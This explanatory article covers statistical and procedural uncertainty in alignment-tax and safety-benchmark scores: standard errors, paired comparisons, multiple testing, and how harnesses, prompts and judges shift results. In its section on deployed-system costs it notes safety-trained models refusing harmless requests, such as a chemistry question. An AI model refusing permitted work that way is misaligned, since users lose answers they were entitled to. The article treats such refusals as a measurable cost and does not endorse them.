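# Measurement uncertainty in reported alignment taxes and safety benchmark scores

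## What an alignment tax and a safety score report

An alignment tax, which some papers call a safety tax, is the capability that an AI model loses when its developers train it to behave safely. Researchers usually estimate it with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. They run the benchmark on the model before and after safety training, then subtract the second score from the first. A safety score comes from a similar test whose prompts ask for something harmful or try to provoke it. The score is the share of prompts on which the model's response counts as safe (in some papers, as unsafe) under a stated rule. Developers consider the two numbers together when they decide whether a safety method is worth the lost capability.

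The term *alignment tax* is older than the measurements. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's earlier page *aligning adds time* was about delay rather than test scores. It proposed that a careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever is less.

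### One question's path to a score

A multiple-choice benchmark might ask which planet has the shortest year, (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Earth or (D) Mars. Software called a harness builds the text that the model receives, runs the model, extracts an answer and computes the score. Someone chose how to do each of these steps and could have chosen differently.

The harness first puts the question into a template, the fixed wording that surrounds every item. The template might print the options with or without letters, add an instruction to answer with one letter, or lay the item out as a conversation. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a conversation for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. In their template, a human asks for a story and the assistant offers the test passage as a draft.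 They also tried LAMBADA in three text formats, one of which kept the original dataset's odd spacing and punctuation. The format affected accuracy much more than the alignment method they were studying did.

The few-shot examples, if there are any, come next. These are solved questions that the evaluator places before the test question to show the model the task and the expected form of answer. The evaluator decides how many to include, which ones and in what order. Without examples, the model may write a paragraph when the harness is set up to score a letter.

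The harness then sends the text to a model. A report needs to specify more than the model's name, because a provider can update a model without renaming it, and a standing instruction placed before the user's text can change the model's behaviour.

A model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the decoding settings determine how such lists become text. At temperature zero, the harness always takes the most likely token. A higher temperature allows less likely tokens to be chosen, so two runs on the planet question can end in different answers. A length limit may cut the response off before the answer appears. Some evaluations generate no text and compare the probabilities the model gives to the four options, but evaluators must still choose a formula for scoring each option. On their own test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Askell and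 colleagues divided the probability of a response given the question by its probability without the question. The more common method is to average the probabilities of the response's tokens. They found that the choice made a significant difference to the scores.

If the model writes text, the harness has to extract the answer from it. A strict rule that accepts only the letter B marks "Mercury, which takes 88 days" as wrong. A looser rule that also accepts the name may credit a response that mentions Mercury only to rule it out.

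Safety scores differ most from capability scores in how responses are graded, because safety prompts have no answer key. Suppose the prompt is "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" One method searches the response for stock refusal phrases. Another uses a judge, a second model instructed to label responses as safe or unsafe. The two methods can give different labels, because a model may apologise and then explain how to force the lock, or may decline in words the search does not cover. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which tests a way of transferring safe behaviour from one model to another, reports both kinds of score, with phrase matching as the primary measure and the benchmarks' own judges as the secondary one.

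Last, the harness averages the planet question's mark of 0 or 1 with the marks for the other questions to get the score. When a test samples several responses per prompt, their scores can be summarized in more than one way. For a test of toxic language, Askell and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from about 100,000, half of them labeled "toxic". They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, at most 20 tokens long, at temperature 1, and an automatic detector gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They reported the plain mean, whereas other researchers had typically reported the highest score among the 25 or the probability that a score passes 0.5. Those two measures gave noisier results that changed less smoothly with model size, although the larger models still became less toxic under the alignment methods. Askell and colleagues used an open-source detector for convenience,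 and its scores correlated at 0.83 with those of the detector that most earlier work had used.

The protocol consists of the questions, prompt, few-shot examples, harness version, decoding settings and scoring rule. Two papers that report results on the same benchmark can share its questions but differ in every other part of the protocol.

### What the subtraction leaves open

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the usual definition as an equation:

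$$\text{tax} = \text{score before safety training} - \text{score after safety training}$$

Both scores come from the same set of benchmarks, and a positive difference means a loss. This sign is a convention. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order and uses the term "safety tax" only when the result is negative.

The equation needs a "before" model, and papers use different ones. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, then teach it to follow instructions and sometimes to reason at length. Safety training can come at the end or be part of the earlier stages. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model in their equation, but the baselines in their experiments are models that already follow instructions. *SAVeR$^2$* uses a reasoning model just before its safety training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow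 instructions with human feedback*, compared their InstructGPT models with GPT-3, a base model, so their tax includes any performance lost in teaching the model to follow instructions. For their simplest comparison, Askell and colleagues ran the same model with and without a long prompt of sample conversations, with no further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) moves the alignment work into pretraining, so no earlier version of the model exists, and the comparison is between separately trained models.

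These differences affect the size of the tax and possibly its direction. Training a base model to follow instructions can raise some scores while safety training lowers them, and a comparison with the base model measures only the combined effect.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much. When Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of safe answers, it lost 10.2 points on IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and 1.1 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), but gained 1.7 on GPQA (graduate-level science). In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), one safety method lowered a similar model's score by 3.7 points on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and raised it by 14.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. That paper counts TruthfulQA as a measure of general usefulness, whereas Askell and colleagues had used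 it to measure alignment. The same gain might therefore count as capability in one paper and as safety in another. Averaging over several benchmarks does not solve this problem, because someone still has to choose which ones to include.

The equation for the tax leaves out the safety gained. In the Llama experiment, the training that lowered the model's IFEval score by 10.2 points also raised its score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 56.6 to 97.3. Sun and colleagues also tried preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with general-purpose data mixed in. This lowered the IFEval score by only 2.8 points, but it raised the StrongREJECT score by less than one point. Ranking the two methods by their tax would therefore favor preference training, even though it barely changed the model's resistance to harmful requests.

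Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, is dissatisfied with the score difference for another reason, which is that no theory stands behind it. Young proposes a "tax rate" that describes the inside of the model. A model represents its input as a long list of numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. The tax rate is

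$$\tau = \lVert P_C v \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the safety direction, with length one, and $P_C v$ is the part of it that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. If safety is at right angles to every capability, the rate is 0 and safety can improve at no cost. If safety lies entirely within the capability space, the rate is 1. A single capability at 60 degrees to safety gives a rate of $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$. The assumption that safety and capabilities are straight-line directions carries a lot of weight here, and Young presents the agreement with earlier experiments as consistency, without claiming it as evidence. The score difference remains the usual measure.

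### Costs of the deployed system

A product can become slower, more expensive or less useful even if the underlying model loses no ability. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates performance taxes from development taxes (researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback) and from the delay before a model is ready to deploy. Subtracting benchmark scores can capture only part of the performance tax. For example, it can miss the waiting time added by a filter that checks responses before users see them. It can also miss the effect of a long alignment prompt, which takes up part of the limited text that a model can process at once. This is one reason Askell and colleagues also trained the effect of their prompt into the model.

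Leike suggests expressing the performance tax as extra compute. If the safer model has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match the original model's performance, the tax is 100%. That figure is closer to what a company pays, but comparing it with a two-point loss on MMLU requires knowing how performance improves with compute.

Refusals of harmless requests can make a product less useful without showing that the model is less capable. Leike counts lost legitimate uses as a performance tax and gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose safety restrictions made some legitimate uses harder. If a language model declines a harmless chemistry question, the user gets no answer, even though the model may well be able to give one. If the same question is part of a benchmark, the refusal scores zero, and the subtraction used to calculate the tax counts it as lost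 capability.

### Standard error, and errors that averaging leaves alone

Scores are percentages, so differences between them are in percentage points. A fall from 60% to 57% is a loss of 3 points, or 5% of the original score. The two figures are easy to confuse in a paper's abstract.

Suppose that a model gets 60 questions right out of 100. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the evaluator kept drawing new sets of questions. For a proportion $p$ on $n$ questions, it is

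$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) to each side, here from about 50 to 70. Intervals constructed in this way contain the score on the whole pool of questions in about 95% of repeated draws. A score of 57 after safety training would fall well inside this one, although a proper comparison of two models needs the standard error of the difference, which can be smaller when both answer the same questions. Precision is expensive: halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

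Error bars can show different quantities in different papers. Ouyang and colleagues use 95% intervals throughout. For example, they report that people preferred their largest model's outputs 85 ± 3% of the time when comparing them with GPT-3's. Askell and colleagues draw bars of one standard error in a comparison of models by human raters. These bars are about half as long as 95% intervals for the same data.

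All of this concerns random error, which raises a score on one draw and lowers it on the next, and which shrinks as the evaluator averages over more questions or runs. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time. If the harness rejects every answer that names Mercury without its letter, a test of 10,000 questions gives a very precise score that is still too low. Askell and colleagues found a systematic error in their toxicity test. After completing a sentence, their aligned models sometimes went on to write the human's reply, usually a cheerful thank-you, and the detector scored that text along with the rest. This lowered measured toxicity by more than the alignment methods did. More prompts would not have removed the error, and a standard error would not have revealed it. The researchers removed it by forbidding the tokens that began such a reply.

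Many papers do not report even the random part of the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers who want to improve on this disagree about where to begin. Some would report the sampling error of every score and every difference, which standard statistics can already supply. Others would standardize the protocol, so that all laboratories run the same test in the same way and a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. A more demanding proposal, from metrology (the science of measurement), is to report an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every known source of error with its size and combines them. Some critics would first establish that the scores measure the same thing, because an error bar cannot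 make two different quantities comparable.

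## The case for reporting sampling error on a fixed test

The simplest remedy is to add an error bar to every score and every difference, without changing the benchmark or the protocol. Miller (2024) argues for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating the questions on a test as a random draw from a very large, unseen pool of similar questions. The test score then estimates the score on the pool, and ordinary statistics apply. Miller recommends that evaluators report standard errors, account for related questions, reduce avoidable noise, compare models question by question, and check in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the difference they care about.

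For a single score the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the mark on question $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average mark. When every mark is 0 or 1, this is almost exactly the earlier formula for a proportion. The general version also handles partial credit. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few to print intervals, but it used the proportion formula even for partial-credit scores, and Miller notes that this tends to make the intervals too wide.

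The proportion formula fails at the ends of the scale, where developers hope safety scores will be. If a model refuses all 100 harmful prompts, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the error bar has zero width, even though the next prompt might well succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which works well near 0 and 100%. For 100 refusals out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

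### Questions that come in groups

Both formulas assume that each question is a separate draw. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

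$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{k \in g}(s_k-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $g$ indexes the groups and $k$ indexes the questions within a group. Within a group, marks on opposite sides of the average cancel, while marks on the same side add up and enlarge the error. If a model always passes or fails all the questions in a group together, the group counts as one question.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that it raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in several languages, but grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

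Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as the clustered formula, raised this to 85%. Ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ, and Qiu got close to 95% only by estimating that variation beforehand from other problems.

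Grouping matters much less on some tests. The software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, but the repository explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect for each test. A safety test that inserts ten harmful requests into each of ten jailbreak templates (texts designed to get around refusals) has the same layout as Qiu's worst case. Its sampling error depends on how much the success of a request depends on the template.

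### Subtracting question by question

If the models before and after safety training had answered separate sets of questions, the variances (squared standard errors) of their scores would add:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Usually both models answer the same questions, and an unluckily hard set lowers both scores. Subtraction removes this shared part of the error. The paired standard error takes account of it through $r$, the correlation between the two models' marks:

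$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A SE_B}$$

For right-or-wrong marks there is a more convenient form, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and $d$ the difference between their scores. The difference on any one question is 1, −1 or 0. The average of its square is $q$ and the square of its average is $d^2$, so

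$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that safety training lowers a model's score from 60% to 58% on 1,000 questions. The model now gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 40 right that it used to get wrong, so $q$ is 0.10 and $d$ is 0.02. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from just above 0 to 4.0 points. Without pairing, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the interval runs from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.3 points.

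A reader cannot work out $q$ from the two scores. A fall from 60% to 58% could come from 20 losses and no gains, with a standard error of 0.4 points, or from 200 losses and 180 gains, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Papers therefore have to report either the paired standard error or the per-question results.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that the paired error of the difference was usually about as large as the error of a single model's score, which is about 30% smaller than the unpaired error. Wang expects larger gains when the two models are closely related, such as a model and its safety-trained version.

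Much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers, and evaluators can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

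Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness with less computation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. For example, if a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1, its expected score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, and the expected score is 75%. The variance between questions also increases about fivefold, and sampling more answers per question does not reduce it. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller suggests scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which involves no random draw.

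### How many questions a two-point loss needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many questions it needs. The usual standard is a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. With the paired variance for right-or-wrong marks, Miller's formula becomes

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{q-d^2}{d^2}$$

For a fall from 60% to 58%, it gives these figures:

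| Comparison | Standard error with 1,000 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 5% change between right and wrong | 0.7 points | about 970 |
| Same questions, 10% change | 1.0 points | about 1,950 |
| Same questions, 20% change | 1.4 points | about 3,920 |
| Different questions for each model | 2.2 points | about 9,490 |

The last row also roughly applies to a reader who has only the two published scores and must treat them as unrelated. Detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many questions, so detecting a one-point loss when 10% of answers change takes about 7,840. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can detect only differences of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

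A small test can therefore make a safety method appear to cause no loss in capability. If two models score the same on 100 questions and 10% of the answers changed, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 6. A paper could truthfully report "no significant loss" even if the true loss was 5 points. To support a claim of no tax, the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say 2 points, and make the claim only if the interval excludes a loss that large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance and also uses paired comparisons and resampling of whole questions.

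### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

All of these calculations concern the unseen pool of questions, but some evaluators care only about the questions on the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to them.

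Benchmark accuracy has sampling error only because a model's answers can vary randomly, so a model that always gives the same answers has none. Generalized accuracy also has error from the choice of questions. The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without enough evidence to tell which is better on similar questions. Wang gives a driving test with published questions as an example where the fixed set is what matters. A claim that safety training has harmed a model's science ability concerns generalized accuracy, since nobody needs the model to answer the benchmark's particular questions.

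Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other fields and rare in AI evaluation. For right-or-wrong answers, a standard form is

$$\log\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}} = \alpha_m + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $P_{mi}$ is the chance that AI model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\alpha_m$ is the model's ability and $\delta_i$ is how easy the question is. The logarithm puts chances between 0 and 1 on a scale without limits, so that ability and easiness can simply add. The method is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed unknowns and the easiness of questions as random draws from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$.

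The evaluator first collects every model's marks on every question, preferably from several attempts. Software then finds the abilities and the spread that best fit all the marks together, so each model's answers help estimate how hard the questions are for the others. To turn an ability into a percentage, the evaluator averages the predicted chance of success over the whole bell curve, which represents the pool of similar questions. The interval comes from the uncertainty in the fitted values. Finally, the evaluator checks whether the fitted pattern resembles the data.

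NIST applied the method to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). Its website summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, shows the GPQA-Diamond results. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals, followed by averages over repeated attempts and then the simple formula.

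The fitted model also provides information about the questions. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for these language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each question more consistently on the table task, but their results varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore do better to add questions to the table task and repeat attempts on the logic task.

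The narrower intervals depend on the assumptions being right. The equation above has no term for a question that safety training makes harder for one model alone, such as a chemistry question that it now refuses. Evaluators can add one, but only if they anticipate the need. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows the effect of omitting a term. Its first mixed model of six language models' results included the subject of each question but not the question itself, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference. Adding the question lowered the error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple pairing. With only two models and unrelated questions, a linear mixed model gives the same answer as the paired test, so the paired test is enough for a single before-and-after comparison.

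### Ten benchmarks and the worst of them

Papers on alignment taxes usually report several benchmarks. Suppose safety training has no effect on capability, and a paper tests this on ten benchmarks with independent errors. The chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If each paired standard error is 1 point, the largest apparent loss will average about 1.5 points, and so will the largest apparent gain. An author who headlines either one would be reporting noise as a tax or a bonus.

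The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of tests. With ten benchmarks, a difference must then reach 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method is less strict. It ranks the results by strength of evidence, applies the Bonferroni standard to the strongest, relaxes the standard for each one after it, and stops at the first result that fails. An author who decides in advance to test only one average over the ten benchmarks needs no correction.

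Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same questions and compared them in all six pairs. At least one false difference appeared in 19% of the simulations. Independent tests would have given 26%, but the rate was lower because the comparisons shared models. Bonferroni's correction reduced it to 4%. The six real models answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 differences between them looked significant, and three remained significant after correction.

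Sampling error can matter even on large tests. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed published MMLU scores for nine models, correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three were not significant even with 14,042 questions. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and the 1.1-point MMLU loss that Sun and colleagues measured after safety training is in the same range. Chandrahas had only total scores, so he could not compare the models question by question. Such a paired analysis might find fewer doubtful gaps.

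A correction has to count every benchmark the researchers ran, including those they left out of the paper. Readers can rarely check whether it does. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' own scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and found scores for only 10.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Many developers may never have run the missing tests, so the gaps don't prove selective reporting, but readers can't tell whether a missing test was never run or was run and left out.

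### Prompts and judges

The main objection to all these intervals is that they account only for a change of questions, while another laboratory will probably also change the prompt, decoding settings or judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that when a judge scores each response separately and favors one system, adding questions does not remove the bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors in tests of safety and political ideology were 53–70% smaller than those that also included the choice of judge and prompt, and that ordinary intervals failed to contain the true value more often as the number of items grew. At those ratios, an error of 1 point would become 2 to 3 points, though some of it may cancel when both models are tested with the same prompt and judge.

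Supporters of error bars can accept that sampling error is only one source of uncertainty. It still sets a minimum on the total, so if a tax is indistinguishable from zero on sampling error alone, accounting for other sources will not make it clearer. The statistics are also largely uncontroversial. Anand, whose work is about what they omit, considers them broadly settled for tests with an answer key.

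Reporting sampling error takes little extra work because the harness has already recorded the score for each item. Chandrahas's free software reads the output of two widely used harnesses and returns the paired difference, its interval and a significance test, without further model runs. Yet in Anand's audit of 628 papers, only 46–67% reported uncertainty of any kind, and fewer than a quarter stated whether the results came from more than one evaluation run.

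## The case for fixing one protocol, and what harness versions change

Advocates of a single protocol want every laboratory to test models in the same way, which would remove the differences in procedure that a standard error does not capture. *OLMES* (2024) proposes such a standard for language models, so that anyone can directly compare a new result obtained under it with existing ones.

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues advise that, until laboratories share a procedure, researchers should not copy scores from other papers unless they can verify that the same code produced them. They develop the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular free program for running benchmarks. This advice matters for alignment taxes because researchers may take the "before" score from a developer's report and measure only the "after"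 score themselves. The change in score then combines the effect of safety training with the effects of every difference between the two protocols.

### How one model gets two scores

A harness that compares the probabilities of the options, instead of reading a written answer, starts by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities. For a question $x$ and an option $y$ with $m$ tokens, the sum is

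$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the total, so this rule tends to favor short options. Suppose one option has two tokens, each with probability 0.3, and another has five, each with probability 0.5. The first wins because its total probability is 0.09, compared with about 0.03 for the second. If the harness divides each total log-probability by the number of tokens, the second wins. The LM Evaluation Harness can also divide by the length in bytes, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Another method, from Askell and colleagues, compares the answer's probability with and without the question.

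Dividing the sums by length can move a score by several points. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B on a French translation of ARC-Challenge. The same run gave 40.3% with plain sums and 46.6% with sums divided by length.

Harnesses also differ in what they score. Biderman and colleagues compared formats that researchers were already using. For ARC-Challenge, one format shows the model only the question and scores the text of each answer, while the other lists lettered options and scores the letters. For MMLU, both formats list the lettered options, but one scores the answer text and the other scores the letters.

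| Model | ARC-Challenge, answer text | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, answer text | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. The 95% intervals are ±2 to 3 points for ARC-Challenge and less than ±1 point for MMLU, so most of these gaps are far too large to be sampling error. Switching ARC-Challenge from answer text to letters raised Mistral-7B's score by 22 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14. GPT-NeoX-20B knows some science but scores near chance when it has to choose letters. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of questions, it scored 72.4% with answer text and 26.5% with letters. Biderman and colleagues read its outputs and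 found that it was failing to follow the letter format.

A harness that lets the model write freely avoids these choices, but its extraction rule can reject correct answers, as in the planet example. Evaluators of commercial models often have to use this method because many providers do not reveal token probabilities. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so a harness that leaves out the markers gives the model unfamiliar input.

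A model's MMLU score also depends on how the evaluator averages the results. MMLU covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. Its official script averages over all the questions, but some evaluators average over the subjects, which changes the result by several points.

### Three programs, three measurements

Biderman and colleagues recount that in 2023 Clémentine Fourrier and colleagues compared three implementations of MMLU: the original code, the LM Evaluation Harness and HELM, a program from Stanford University. The three gave the same models widely different scores and ranked them differently.

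More recent software has the same problem. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the LM Evaluation Harness, a version of HELM, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Each test used 300 questions per benchmark, with no solved examples and no random sampling of tokens. The highest and lowest scores were 21.7 points apart on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points apart on BBQ, a test of social bias. Even if each program had drawn its own 300 questions, the standard error of a difference would be only about 4 points.

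Although the settings had the same names, the programs scored different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, the LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the official answer texts, while Inspect compared those of the letters A to D. Li and colleagues present this as a case study and do not attribute the gap to any one choice. In a separate experiment within one harness, they could reverse the ranking of two models on each of five benchmarks by changing the prompt, examples, decoding or scoring rule.

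In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, "harness" usually means the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The effect is sometimes smaller. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organize scattered information, the choice of agent software moved the average over nine models by less than a point in either direction, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. But the choice of software changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 5.3 points. An alignment tax compares one model before and after training, so a small average effect over nine models is only limited evidence that the software won't distort the measured tax.

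### What a new version changes

Thellmann and colleagues noticed small discrepancies between versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.3 of the LM Evaluation Harness and looked for the cause. They ran Mistral-7B on the 1,172 questions of the French ARC-Challenge with several batch sizes (the number of questions processed at once). At equal batch sizes, the plain score was identical in both versions, and the length-adjusted score differed by at most 0.17 points, or two questions.

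The cause was a change in how the harness sorted questions into batches. The harness pads shorter inputs in a batch to a common length. Computers round their calculations, so a different grouping can slightly change the probabilities. If two options are almost tied, this can change the model's answer. When Thellmann and colleagues restored the old sorting, the newer version reproduced the older score exactly. They also found that version 0.4.3 treated task descriptions as templates and removed their trailing line breaks, which slightly changed the MMLU scores.

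These effects are much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points for a test of this size. Other updates change scores far more. Biderman and colleagues mention that harness versions before 0.4.0 scored MMLU by answer text, whereas the original MMLU method uses answer letters. Going by their figures for Mistral-7B, that change alone shifts the score by about ten points. A version number therefore helps readers only if they can find out what changed.

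The numerical format used to store the model can also affect scores. In 54 comparisons of a 16-bit format with a compressed 4-bit one, Li and colleagues found a median difference of 1.7 points and a maximum of 20.7. The ranking of their three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 settings. An evaluator who tests the original model in one format and the safety-trained model in the other could mistake the effect of compression for an alignment tax.

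### Rescoring other laboratories' models

In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) provide a rare check on published scores. They build diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing strictly from left to right. To check their evaluation code, they tested four models from other groups under their own protocol and compared 18 scores with the published ones. The median difference was about 2 points. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no difference exceeded 2.3 points.

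On two programming tests, Xue and colleagues measured scores more than 13 points below the published ones. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on HumanEval, compared with a published 57.9%. Its developers had used a sampling temperature and a separate program to clean up the generated code, while Xue and colleagues always took the model's most confident choice. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP, another set of Python problems, compared with a published 75.9%. The questions also differed in that case, because the developers had used a selection of 378 problems and Xue and colleagues used 500.

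The new score was lower in 12 of the 18 comparisons, higher in five and practically the same in one. This is consistent with developers choosing settings that suit their own models, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

Xue and colleagues reasonably take the two-point median as a sign that their code works. But two points is a lot for someone measuring an alignment tax, since Sun and colleagues found an MMLU loss of only 1.1 points after safety training. If a researcher gave Dream-7B safety training that had no effect, tested it under the new protocol and subtracted the result from the published HumanEval score, they would report a tax of 13 points.

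### What the proposed standards require

*OLMES* comes closest to a fixed protocol. It specifies how to format the questions, which solved examples to include, whether to score letters or answer text, and how to adjust the probabilities for length. But it focuses on base models and leaves rules for extracting answers and dividing prompts into chat messages to future work. Measuring an alignment tax would require these rules most, because most safety-trained models are chat models.

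Government bodies have preferred general practices to fixed settings. In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft that was open for comment until March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network is a group of government AI evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance is that evaluators should always score answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their goal, because a prompt that does not suit a model reveals little about what the model can do.

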